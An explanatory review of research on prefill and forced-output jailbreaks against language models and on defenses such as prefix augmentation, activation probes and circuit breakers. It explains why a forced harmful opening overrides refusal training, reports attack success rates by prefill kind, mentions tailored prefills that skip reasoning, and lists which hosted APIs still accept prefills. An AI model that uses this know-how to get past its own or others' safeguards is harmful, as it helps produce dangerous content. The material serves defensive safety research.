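# Representation-level safety defenses against prefilled and forced outputs

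## What is a forced output, and why does refusal training fail against it?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by continuing whatever text it already has. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests. This training mostly works on plain requests, but it works much less well when someone other than the model writes the first words of the answer. A model that would have refused to explain how to make a weapon will often continue an explanation that has already been started.

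A forced output is an answer in which the model did not freely choose all of the words. The simplest way to get one is with a prefill, which is text that someone else places at the start of the model's answer. Representation-level defenses try to prevent harmful forced outputs by working on the model's internal state instead of the words it emits. Some, called circuit breakers, disrupt generation when the internal state looks harmful. Others train the model to keep refusing even when its internals are damaged, or attach a monitor that reads the internal state while the model writes.

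### How a model writes an answer

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given all the tokens so far. A sampling rule picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text.

A conversation reaches the model as one long string. A chat template, a fixed pattern of special markers, shows where the user's and assistant's turns start, and the model's answer is whatever follows the last marker. Anyone who controls the string can put words after that marker. The model continues from them as it would from its own words, because the input doesn't record who wrote each token.

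The model is a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer it computes a vector of several thousand numbers for every token, called an activation (papers also use "hidden state" and "representation"). A token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones. A prefill comes after the user's tokens, so it leaves the activations at those tokens (the prompt side) unchanged and affects only the response side.

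A direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations. Some directions correspond to recognizable behaviors, and researchers can turn refusal off by removing the refusal direction, or on by adding it. A probe is a small classifier, often a weighted sum with a threshold, that predicts a property such as harmfulness from activations. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the signal of harm is much clearer at assistant-turn markers inserted into a half-written answer than at the answer's own tokens.

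Several defenses also change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine all of these computations. They mostly use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million.

### Why one forced opening is enough

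The probability that a model gives a particular answer is a product. If x is the request and the answer y consists of the tokens y₁, y₂, … up to y_T, then

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any model that generates text one token at a time.

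Now split a harmful answer into an opening and a rest. Suppose safety training has pushed the probability of the opening down to 0.001, and suppose the harmful rest has probability 0.9 once the opening is in place. Left alone, the model gives this answer with probability 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009, less than once in a thousand tries. If an attacker supplies the opening, the first factor drops out and the probability is 0.9. (A real model has many possible harmful openings, whose probabilities add up, but the argument is the same for each.)

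More training of the same kind doesn't help against forced outputs. If it lowers the probability of the harmful opening to one in a million, the probability of an unforced harmful output falls a thousandfold, but the forced probability stays at 0.9. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, a hypothetical model that gives the first harmful token probability 0 and everything after it probability 1. Such a model would look perfectly safe in any test that lets it write its own answers. A defense against forced outputs has to lower the probability that the model continues a harmful opening, or cut the generation off.

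### How much the attacker controls

A prefill of a few words is the weakest form of forcing. How far an attacker can go beyond it depends mostly on whether the model runs on a company's servers or has open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own machine.

| What the attacker controls | Hosted service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| A short prefill, up to a few dozen tokens | Some services and models | Yes |
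| A deep prefill: hundreds or thousands of tokens that already contain harmful content | Only where the service takes prefills, and within its length limits | Yes |
| Which tokens the model may produce at every step (forced decoding) | Only through restricted features such as output schemas | Yes |
| The activations | No | Yes |
| The weights | No, though some companies sell fine-tuning | Yes |

Support for prefills on hosted services has changed quickly. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide still online in July 2025, recommended prefills for enforcing formats, skipping preambles and keeping a character consistent in role-play. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, only Claude 4.5 and earlier models now accept a prefill, and every other model returns an error. Of the models that accept one, Anthropic has already retired Sonnet 4.5 and deprecated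 Opus 4.5 on its own platforms. On models that reject prefills, callers can still write earlier assistant turns and pass them off as Claude's, but a user message has to follow them, so the model always generates the first token of its new answer.

Claude Fable 5.2 also rejects forced tool calls and some values of the sampling settings, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. The main way callers can still force output is through structured output, which makes the response follow a schema that the caller supplies. Anthropic offers this feature for data formats, but it constrains every token.

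The newest Claude models also reject a request if the caller has edited the conversation before a block of the model's reasoning, unless the caller agrees to drop the block. This restriction resembles a defense against prefills, but Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives its purpose as hindering distillation, or training another model on Claude's reasoning.

Other companies have kept the feature. Huawei Cloud offers prefix completion for DeepSeek-V3.2, according to documentation it updated in August 2026, and SiliconFlow accepts a prefix for hosted models such as GLM-5.1. Alibaba Cloud's *Specify prefix continuation (Partial mode)* shows that Alibaba offered it for its Qwen models in 2025. *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, a page for LiteLLM, a library that relays requests to many providers, lists DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic as supporting it, though for Anthropic this now holds only for the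 older models. Mistral's *Prefix Use Cases* even advertises prefixes as a protection against jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals). This makes sense because the operator of an app can force a safe opening as easily as an attacker can force a harmful one.

A company that keeps its weights private can block prefill attacks by rejecting any request that contains a prefill, without changing the model. Nobody can enforce this for a model with published weights, and most of the services that still accept prefills host such models. For these models, the defense has to come from training.

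### Shallow alignment

Qi and colleagues investigated why ordinary safety training leaves the second factor so high. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat, an assistant that Meta released in 2023, began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base version of the same model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers prefilled its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1%, because base models are trained on enough human text to continue such an opening as a refusal. A developer can therefore make a model look safe by training it to do little more than begin its answers with a stock refusal phrase.

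To test whether safety training mainly changes a model's first few output tokens, Qi and colleagues compared each aligned model with its base version, token by token, on harmful answers written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5. They measured the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. It was high at the first few tokens and much lower after that, where the aligned model's predictions were nearly the same as the base model's. They call this shallow safety alignment.

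It also makes safety training easy to undo. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% within six gradient steps, and the largest changes were again at the opening tokens.

They attribute the shallowness mostly to missing data. In supervised training, the model imitates answers that people wrote, and people don't naturally write answers that start explaining how to build a bomb and then decline. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded on its own answers. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what it would have written next. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead attribute the shallowness to the training signal. They argue that the gradient, which determines how the weights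 change, is stronger for early tokens and fades for later ones.

They support this with an experiment on output tokens. At each step, they ran the base model alongside the aligned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and lowered the score of every token that the base model scored higher than the aligned model did, in proportion to the difference. The success rate of attacks with four-token prefills fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. This shows that the attack depends on preferences left over from the base model, but not that fading gradients are the reason they remain, since missing data would have the same effect. The method also takes a lot of compute to deploy, because a second model has to run for every token.

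### Training on refusals that come late

If the missing data are the trouble, one can supply them. Qi and colleagues built 256 triplets, each consisting of a harmful instruction x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. In training they showed the model the instruction together with the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and rewarded it for producing the refusal from there. The resulting texts break off mid-sentence and turn to "I cannot fulfill your request", which is hardly natural English, and that is why no ordinary dataset contains them. This method is prefix augmentation. Its loss has two parts:

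α × E[−log P(r | x, h₁…h_k)] + (1 − α) × E[−log P(y′ | x′)]

The first term trains the late refusals. In half of cases k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the other half it is a random length from 1 to 100 tokens. The second term trains on harmless instructions x′ paired with the model's own original answers y′, to keep the model from drifting on everyday requests. The weight α was 0.2.

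The attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer under attack, fell by more than 90%. *SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the recipe with LoRA on a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and found an even larger drop.

| Prefilled tokens | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before → after (Qi and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before → after (Fang and colleagues) |
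|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% → 2.8% | not tested |
| 10 | 51.5% → 2.9% | 81.5% → 0.6% |
| 20 | 56.1% → 3.4% | 78.8% → 0.6% |
| 40 | 57.0% → 4.5% | 68.5% → 0.6% |

Qi and colleagues' model scored only slightly lower on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, falling from 51.8 to 49.5, and its scores on knowledge, mathematics and coding tests barely changed. The model also became more resistant to attacks that don't directly manipulate its answer. One of these, GCG, searches for a string of odd characters to append to the request, and its success rate on one benchmark fell from 65.6% to 19.0%.

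These results are strong for 256 examples and an ordinary loss. They support the missing-data account because, once the examples existed, the gradients at later positions were evidently strong enough for the model to learn from them. Any representation-level defense has to beat prefix augmentation, since it takes little compute and needs no access to activations.

Its tests were narrow, however. The longest prefill was 40 tokens, well within the 100-token range the model had trained on, so the tests don't show what happens after a thousand. They also let the model write freely once the prefill ended, whereas an attacker who controls every step can block a refusal when it starts. Adversarial fine-tuning on harmful data still broke the augmented model. Qi and colleagues expect that adaptive attacks may also succeed. In Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, co-author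 Prateek Mittal says deep alignment is necessary for robust defenses but insufficient on its own.

Work in 2026 has mostly tried to get the same depth by other methods. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a staged curriculum to DPO, a training method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens of harmful answers, and it resisted prefills better. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) train the model to play a character with sound values, using adapted personality questionnaires and only a few refusals. They report more resistance to prefills than with standard fine-tuning.

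Fang and colleagues' system puts a probe in front of the retrained model to sort requests by risk. The probe reads the last layer, and it often misclassified prefill attacks as harmless. The full system let through 3.3% to 5.5% of prefill attacks, more than the retrained model did alone.

### What counts as a successful attack

All of these percentages depend on a rule for deciding which answers are harmful. The simplest rule is to search the answer for stock refusals such as "I cannot" and count any answer without one as a success for the attacker. With forced outputs, this rule makes errors in both directions. It counts gibberish after the prefill as a success, even though gibberish helps nobody, and it counts full instructions followed by an apology as a refusal. Subtracting the refusal rate (the share of harmful requests that the model refuses) from 100% doesn't give the ASR either, because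 some answers are neither refusals nor harmful.

Most researchers now use a judge, a second language model that reads the request and the answer and rates the harm. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4. Judges make mistakes too, and they need a threshold for harm, so an answer that offers vague hints may count as harmful under one judge and not under another. For prefill attacks, researchers must also decide whether to include the attacker's words in the text the judge rates. If they do, the judge may rate the answer harmful because of the prefill, even when the model adds nothing to it.

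An attack's success rate also depends on the number of tries. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time and the tries are independent. Five tries give the attacker about a 10% chance of at least one success, and 115 tries give about 90%. Someone who wants one working answer will keep trying, so the higher figure may well be more realistic, but readers can't compare it with a single-try figure from another paper.

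### Prefill attacks on recent open-weight models

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), from the nonprofit institute FAR.AI, was the largest study of such attacks at the time. It covered 50 model configurations from six providers and 23 kinds of prefill. Each kind had five variants for each of 179 unambiguously harmful requests, making 115 prefills per request. Most of the requests were about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

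Two judge models scored every answer without seeing the prefill. One gave a graded score for how far the answer would help with the harmful task, and the other a plain yes or no. An attack succeeded only if the first score reached at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the second judge agreed. From these verdicts Struppek and colleagues computed two rates:

- The best-attack rate takes each kind of prefill separately, counts a request as broken if any of the five variants worked, and reports the figure for the most successful kind.
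- The any-attack rate counts a request as broken if any of the 115 prefills worked.

They also sent every request 115 times with no prefill, to separate the effect of prefilling from the effect of repeated attempts. Repetition alone got the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 to give a harmful answer to 83% of the requests.

With prefills, the any-attack rate was close to 100% for almost every model. Among six large recent models, the best-attack rate was 74% for GLM-4.7 and over 90% for four others, including Kimi-K2-Thinking, which had been among the most reliable at refusing plain requests. Small and large models were about equally vulnerable within the Llama 3, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS families, and the larger models did worse in the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family. We would expect this from the chain rule if developers give models of every size the same kind of refusal training.

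The success of a prefill depended heavily on its wording. Across the six models, a bland phrase of agreement worked on an average of 19.6% of requests, while the most successful kind of prefill averaged 73.7%. Tests that use only a bland "Sure, I can help" therefore measure a defense against one of the weakest prefill attacks.

Some reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, held up better. Against Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most effective kind of prefill worked on about 32% of requests, and at least one of the 115 kinds worked on 75%. When the attacker prefilled the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the model typically noted that the request was disallowed and then refused, and at least one prefill worked on 25% of requests. But an attacker who controls the prefill can also skip the reasoning stage, which raised that rate to at least 99%. Prefills tailored to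 how GPT-OSS-120B reasons reached 92.2% without skipping the reasoning. Against Qwen3-Next Thinking, tailored prefills that also ended the reasoning early reached 83.8%.

Skipping the reasoning made GPT-OSS-120B less capable. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 96.2% without a prefill. Prefills lowered it by 10 to 54 percentage points depending on their kind, though the tailored prefill lowered it by only 4.8. But as Struppek and colleagues point out, many harmful requests require facts more than reasoning.

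For reasoning models, the measured attack success rate also depends heavily on the scoring rule. In most of these models, a successful attack produced harmful content in the chain of thought, often as step-by-step instructions, followed by a refusal in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes, which is reasonable because anyone who runs the model locally can read the chain of thought. Scoring only the final answers would have counted many of them as refusals.

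The study used general questions rather than specialized technical ones, and it did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. A manual review found a few misjudged answers, but not enough to change the pattern. The study tested models as their developers released them, so its results reflect ordinary safety training and provide little evidence about models with prefix augmentation or a circuit breaker.

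For comparison, Struppek and colleagues tested versions of three of the models whose weights other people had edited to remove the ability to refuse. With five tries per request and no prefill, these versions gave harmful answers to 78.2% of requests for Qwen3-Next Thinking, 91.6% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 98.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. All the prefills combined had about the same success rates on the unedited models, but with 115 tries per request. When another model compared the answers for clarity and depth, it chose the edited Qwen models' answers over the prefilled ones in more than 85% of cases. For GPT-OSS, it chose the prefilled answers about as often.

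## What happens inside the model when its opening words are forced?

The chain rule explains why a forced opening is enough to make a model comply, but not what happens inside the model. After a prefill, the model may no longer represent the request as harmful, or it may still do so and comply anyway. Experiments on open-weight models suggest the second explanation, and that whether the model complies depends on roughly the first ten tokens of the answer.

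### Why a prefill leaves the prompt side intact

Tokens influence each other only through attention. In every layer, units called attention heads gather information for each token from other positions, as a weighted average. The weight that the token at position t gives to position s is

w(t, s) = exp(a(t, s)) / [exp(a(t, 1)) + … + exp(a(t, t))]

where a(t, s) is a score that the head computes from the two tokens' activations. The sum stops at t (researchers call such models causal), so in the first layer nothing after position t can affect the activation there. The second layer works only from first-layer activations at positions up to t, so later tokens can't reach it either, and the same goes for every layer above. This is why a prefill leaves the prompt side exactly as it was.

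Those activations carry at least two signals that matter for safety. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models represent harmfulness and refusal as different directions. The harm signal is clearest at the last token of the user's instruction, and the refusal signal at the template markers that follow it. To tell the two apart, they took harmless instructions and asked the model whether the instructions could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harm direction changed the answer from no to yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at no, even though the same push makes a model refuse ordinary requests. Both signals appear before the first token of a prefill, so a prefill can't weaken them there.

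Reworded prompts can suppress a model's internal harm signal, its refusal signal, or both. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured these signals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three kinds of successful jailbreak. Asking the model to play a persona suppressed the refusal signal but kept the harm signal. Having another model paraphrase the request suppressed the harm signal but kept the refusal signal, and disguising the request as a coding task suppressed both. While the model was writing its harmful answer, the harm signal came back strongly for the first two attacks and moderately for the coding disguise, so a model can fail to detect harm in a request but still detect it in its own answer.

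### A strong harm signal and no refusal

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) analyzes prefill attacks in a series of experiments, mostly on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. The model normally refused all the harmful requests used, which came from AdvBench, a standard set. When the attack forced it to begin its response with a three-word phrase of agreement, its refusal rate fell to 3%.

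Kwon also trained a probe on the activation at the last prompt token to separate harmful from harmless requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, the requests that the model complied with under attack scored 0.975 on average. Harmful requests that it refused without the prefill scored 0.966, and harmless ones scored 0.055. Three other small models showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.91 to 0.98 for the requests they complied with.

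The match between 0.975 and 0.966 is not very informative, because the prefill can't alter the activation that the probe reads, and the two groups contain almost the same requests, since nearly every request flipped. The probe does show that the harm signal was strong to begin with, so the model's compliance wasn't due to overlooking the harm.

A weaker prefill allowed a better test because the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. In random pairs of one refused and one answered request, the refused request had the higher harm score 63% of the time at a layer chosen in advance and 72% at the best layer, compared with 50% expected by chance. The harm signal apparently influences whether the model refuses, but a strong prefill overrides it.

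### Putting the signal back

To find out where the override happens, Kwon added the harm direction to the model's activations during the attack and counted how often refusal returned. A cruder version of this experiment shows why controls matter. Replacing the whole activation at the start of the answer with one from harmful prompts restored refusal in 100% of cases, but so did using one from harmless prompts, because any large enough disturbance interrupted the harmful continuation and made the model refuse again.

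Adding only the harm direction gave a smaller and more specific effect. At layer 12, it restored refusal on 48% of harmful requests, compared with an average of 14% for 24 random directions of the same length. When the direction was fitted on separate prompts, it restored refusal on 42%, compared with 13% for random directions. So part of the effect is still generic disturbance, but most of it depends on using the right direction.

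Kwon then varied the position. The window covered 22 tokens: four of prefill and 18 that the model generated.

| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Refusals under attack |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
| Onset token only | 9% |
| First half of the window | 42% |
| Whole window | 41% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole window, at half strength | 0% |

Doubling the strength in the second half kept the comparison fair, because it gave those 11 tokens the same total push as the whole window got. It still had almost no effect, so the position of the push matters as well as the amount. In a follow-up, the effect had already levelled off by the first third of the window.

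The early window also has to include the attacker's prefilled tokens. When Kwon left the prefill unchanged and added the direction only to tokens the model generated, at most 3% of refusals came back. Recovery also depended on the prefill's wording. At the same strength, the method restored 86% of refusals after a one-word prefill but only 6% to 12% after a longer one that promised detailed instructions.

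Kwon got better results with a richer signal. Kwon averaged the model's activations over the first half of its answers to 260 harmful requests, once while it refused normally and once while it complied under attack. Subtracting the complying average from the refusing average gives a vector that points toward refusal. Adding this vector over the first half of the answer restored refusal on 74% of 100 other requests. Adding it over the whole answer restored refusal on 78%, while a random vector of the same length gave 0%. On harmless requests with the same prefill, refusals rose only from 12% to 18%. Results were similar for Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters.

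This shows that the model can still refuse with the prefill in place, but it is weaker evidence of how the prefill prevents refusal. The vector comes from activations recorded while the model was writing refusals, so it's not very surprising that adding it produces more refusals. Kwon raises this objection to a similar experiment on another part of the network, and it seems to apply here too.

### Ordinary continuation or a disabled safety mechanism?

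A prefill might suppress whatever safety training built into the model, or it might just make a fitting continuation more likely, as any text does. Kwon uses an attention experiment to try to distinguish between these explanations.

During the first nine generation steps, Kwon stopped the new tokens from attending to the prefill by adding ln(1 − λ) to the attention score a(t, s) from each new token t to each prefill token s. This multiplies exp(a(t, s)) by 1 − λ. With λ = 1, the prefill tokens get zero weight, and the softmax scales up the remaining weights so that they still sum to 1. The intervention doesn't affect the first generated token, which the model computes at the last prefill token, so the experiment tests what keeps a harmful answer going rather than what starts it.

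Blocking attention to any tokens might disrupt the model, so the control blocked attention to other prompt tokens that had received the same total attention as the prefill. Kwon matched the totals for each request because a few tokens, such as the marker that opens the sequence, receive far more attention than the prefill does. Another control applied the same block later in the answer.

Base models are the decisive comparison because they have no learned refusal mechanism. If prefills worked by disabling such a mechanism, cutting the link should have little effect on base models.

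| What Kwon blocked | Refusals, 1.5B chat model | Harmful content, 1.5B chat model | Harmful content, 1.5B base model | Harmful content, 7B base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | 51% | 64% | 68% |
| Early attention to the prefill | 24% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Equal attention to other tokens | 1% | 50% | 64% | 66% |
| Late attention to the prefill | 4% | 53% | 61% | 68% |

The cut reduced harmful content by 33 percentage points in the chat model and by 39 in its base version. Kwon concludes that the prefill keeps the answer on course through ordinary continuation, and that safety training mainly determines what the model does once the prefill loses that influence. The chat model then sometimes refuses, while the base model's answer just degrades.

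I think "mainly" is the right word in this conclusion because the two models differed slightly. Of the probability that the cut took away from the compliant continuation, 24% went to refusal words in the chat model and 3% in the base model. Safety training evidently left some tendency to refuse, but Kwon can't tell whether the prefill had been suppressing it or whether a refusal is just the next most likely continuation. The cut also restored only 24% of refusals, so most of the attack's effect on refusal remained. In the 7B chat model, it eliminated harmful content but didn't raise the refusal rate.

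### How far these results reach

Kwon, an independent researcher working alone, ran the full set of experiments on only two models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini. The prefill also cut refusals in larger models, from 98% to 24% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% on the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium, but no model in the study was close to the size of a frontier model. Most of the harmful requests came from AdvBench, whose phrasing is quite uniform. The probe scored AdvBench requests at 0.97 but unsafe requests from another set at only 0.49, so it had partly learned AdvBench's style. Most of the experiments also used one bland prefill, although Struppek and colleagues found that wording changes success rates several-fold. Kwon counted refusals by matching stock phrases, but a scoring artifact is unlikely because a separate score for harmful content consistently moved in the opposite direction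 to the refusal rate.

In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that moves a phrase inviting continuation from the end of the user's turn to just after that turn. They identified a few attention heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat that promote continuation and a few that promote safety. Multiplying the output of three continuation heads by five raised the attack's success rate on AdvBench from 16% to 64%, while doing the same to three safety heads instead lowered it to 4%.

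This supports the idea of a competition between continuing and refusing, but it seems hard to reconcile with another of Kwon's results. Kwon switched off each of the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B one at a time, and none of these changes reduced refusal of plain harmful requests. The difference between the models may fully explain this. A single head may also be able to change the outcome when an attack has made it close, but not when the model would refuse anyway.

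In *J-Anchor* (2026), Yang, Zhao and Li tracked the harm and refusal signals token by token through the prefill, using a method that translates activations into the words they make more likely. Both signals weakened, and by the end of the prefill the refusal signal had fallen to the level seen for harmless requests. The harm signal stayed above that level and remained detectable as the model continued writing. When an attack failed, the refusal signal recovered more strongly during generation than when it succeeded.

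Readings taken at forced tokens need some caution because they partly reflect whichever words were forced. Kwon found that the harm reading at the start of the answer fell from 2.80 to 0.22 under the attack, and that an unrelated, harmless opening lowered it even further, to −0.82. Yang and colleagues measured their signals relative to harmless answers, which should remove some of this effect but perhaps not all.

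### Can a model tell that the opening wasn't its own?

If the harm signal survives a prefill, the model might be able to identify the answer as unintended afterward. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, using ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. After each answer they asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" On requests where the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models labeled an average of 25.3% of the prefilled answers as intended.

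That figure needs a baseline, because some models claim nearly everything they write and others very little. Nguyen and colleagues therefore subtracted each model's claim rate for prefilled answers from its rate for normal answers. This recognition gap was largest for Qwen3-14B, at 74 percentage points, though even that model claimed 12.7% of its prefilled answers. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had small or negative gaps.

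Removing the refusal direction from the weights of six models shrank the gap to within 6 points of zero in all six, in four of them mostly because the edited models claimed more of the forced answers as their own. Much of the apparent self-knowledge therefore seems to depend on the same mechanisms as refusal. The models' explanations also fit this, since Llama models mostly cited their policies and Gemma models mostly cited a failure of their safety protocols.

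The refusal direction explains only part of the gap, however. Removing a random direction also narrowed the gap in the four models between 8 and 14 billion parameters, and in Qwen3-14B it narrowed the gap about as much as removing the refusal direction did. The two interventions differed most clearly in Gemma-3-27B, where the gap averaged 17.6 points after removing a random direction and 2.4 after removing the refusal direction.

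When the prefill was harmless and on an unrelated subject, the gap disappeared in the Qwen models but remained in the Gemma models. This suggests that the Qwen models had been reacting to harmful content rather than to someone else having written the opening. The question's wording also mattered. When asked whether anyone had tampered with the answer, the Qwen models almost always said no, with or without a prefill.

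In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used harmless preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, to avoid confusing prefill detection with refusal. They forced openings that argued against the model's usual choice. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these as not its own, depending on the type of prefill, and never disowned text it had written. With stronger prompting, it identified up to 95% of one type. But detecting a prefill and resisting it were nearly unrelated (a correlation of 0.08 across models and conditions), and Opus 4.5 often identified an opening as not its own after going along with it.

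There is also evidence that models distinguish text they didn't write from their own without being prompted to. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that chat models had lower entropy, meaning less uncertainty about the next token, when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's. The difference was essentially absent at about 2 billion parameters and grew with model size. This matters for Kwon's conclusion because the models in the main experiments are around the size at which the effect is missing. Larger models may treat a forced opening less passively, although Struppek and colleagues' results show that they usually continue it anyway.

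### What this predicts for a defense

Making the model more sensitive to harm in the prompt should do little against prefills, since that signal is already strong. When Kwon added the harm direction only at prompt positions, refusal didn't return. Adding it at every position restored 58% of refusals but also made the model refuse 40% of harmless requests, compared with 12% when it was added only at response positions.

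A defense that changes the model's behavior should therefore act early on the response side, ideally while the model is still processing the attacker's tokens. Yang and colleagues' J-Anchor does this. It records the harm and refusal signals at the assistant-turn marker just before the prefill, and if they are high enough, it sets a target for the refusal signal. At each prefill token it raises the signal to the target if it falls short, and it intervenes again if the signal drops during generation. This substantially reduced the success of both short and deep prefills without retraining. Acting early may matter less for methods that change the weights. Qi and colleagues' prefix augmentation trained a model to refuse after dozens of harmful tokens, whereas Kwon's experiments only changed the activations of a model without that training.

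The other option is to connect the surviving harm signal to something that stops the answer. Chua and colleagues' method, HARC, fine-tunes the model so that harmful content activates the harm and refusal directions together, both in the prompt and over the first 32 tokens of the answer. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it lowered the average success rate of four jailbreaks from 43% to 9%. It did worst against the coding disguise, which produces little harm signal and still succeeded 29% of the time. HARC should work better against prefills because they leave the harm signal in place, but only its training on the answer's tokens could help, and Chua and colleagues tested only attacks that work through the prompt. A monitor outside the model could instead read the harm signal and halt generation.

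Asking the model to report on itself looks much less promising. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned nine models to disown prefilled answers, and all six with at least 8 billion parameters got better at it. But most of the nine models also became more likely to comply with the prefill, by as much as 28.6 percentage points.

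## How do circuit breakers work, and do they stop prefilled harmful answers?

A circuit breaker changes the activations that a model computes while processing harmful text, so that the model can't continue that text coherently, whoever wrote the beginning. Unlike prefix augmentation, which trains a model to refuse after a harmful opening, it doesn't train the model to produce particular words. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and reported that it cut the success rate of prefill attacks from 95.0% to 4.9% on one model and from 84.9% to 3.3% on another. Other groups have since found similar results on models from 2023 and 2024. There is much less evidence about long prefills and newer models, and one test on a newer model found almost no effect.

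### Representation rerouting step by step

The training method, representation rerouting (RR), uses two copies of the same model. One stays frozen and provides the original activations. The other has LoRA adapters in all its linear layers from layer 0 to layer 20, and training changes only those adapters.

Training also needs two collections of text. For the circuit breaker set, Zou and colleagues had an uncensored model write short harmful requests and answers in many categories. They discarded any that closely matched HarmBench, the set of harmful requests they later used for testing. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound harmful, which the model should handle as before. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most plain harmful requests, they added examples of refusals.

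At each step, both copies process the same texts. Let h be the frozen copy's activation for some token and h′ the trained copy's activation for the same token. On circuit breaker text, the loss is

L_s = ReLU(cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ × ‖h′‖)

The cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose activations had only two numbers and the frozen copy gave (3, 4). If the trained copy gives (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and the loss is high. If it gives (4, −3), the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0 and the loss is zero. The loss applies ReLU to the cosine, which turns negative values into zero, so (−3, −4), with a cosine of −1, also has zero loss. This loss therefore doesn't push activations past a right angle.

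A right angle is enough to disrupt the output because activations have thousands of dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so an activation at right angles to its original is about as unrelated to it as a random vector would be. The later layers then compute the next word from a vector that has little in common with the one they normally receive. The loss doesn't specify a new direction for the activation, so the result is usually nonsense rather than a refusal.

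On retain text, the loss is the distance between the two activations:

L_r = ‖h − h′‖₂

The retain loss is stricter than cosine similarity because it penalizes changes in a vector's length as well as its direction. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1, but the distance between them is 5.

The total loss at step t of T is

L = α(1 − t/2T) × L_s + α(t/2T) × L_r

Zou and colleagues used α = 10 and T = 150 for Llama-3. The weight on the rerouting loss, which disrupts harmful activations, falls from 10 to 7.5 halfway through training and to 5 at the end, while the weight on the loss that preserves other activations rises from 0 to 2.5 and then to 5. For Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 they used α = 5. For both models, they applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20, and training took 20 minutes on one GPU.

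They also tried pushing harmful activations toward random vectors. Most versions failed to converge on Llama-3. The one that converged had an average attack success rate of 9.7% across six attacks, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss.

### Why the training answers have no requests

If a model already refuses well and the training text starts with a harmful request, the activations that follow may partly reflect the model's tendency to refuse. Rerouting them could damage the refusal mechanism and would miss the activations that occur after an attack gets past it.

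For Llama-3, Zou and colleagues therefore removed harmful requests from the circuit breaker set and kept the answers. With no request to refuse, the model's activations at the answer's tokens should be closer to those it has when it complies. Adding these answers without their requests lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving refusals out of the retain set lowered the average to 0.6% but weakened the model's general abilities.

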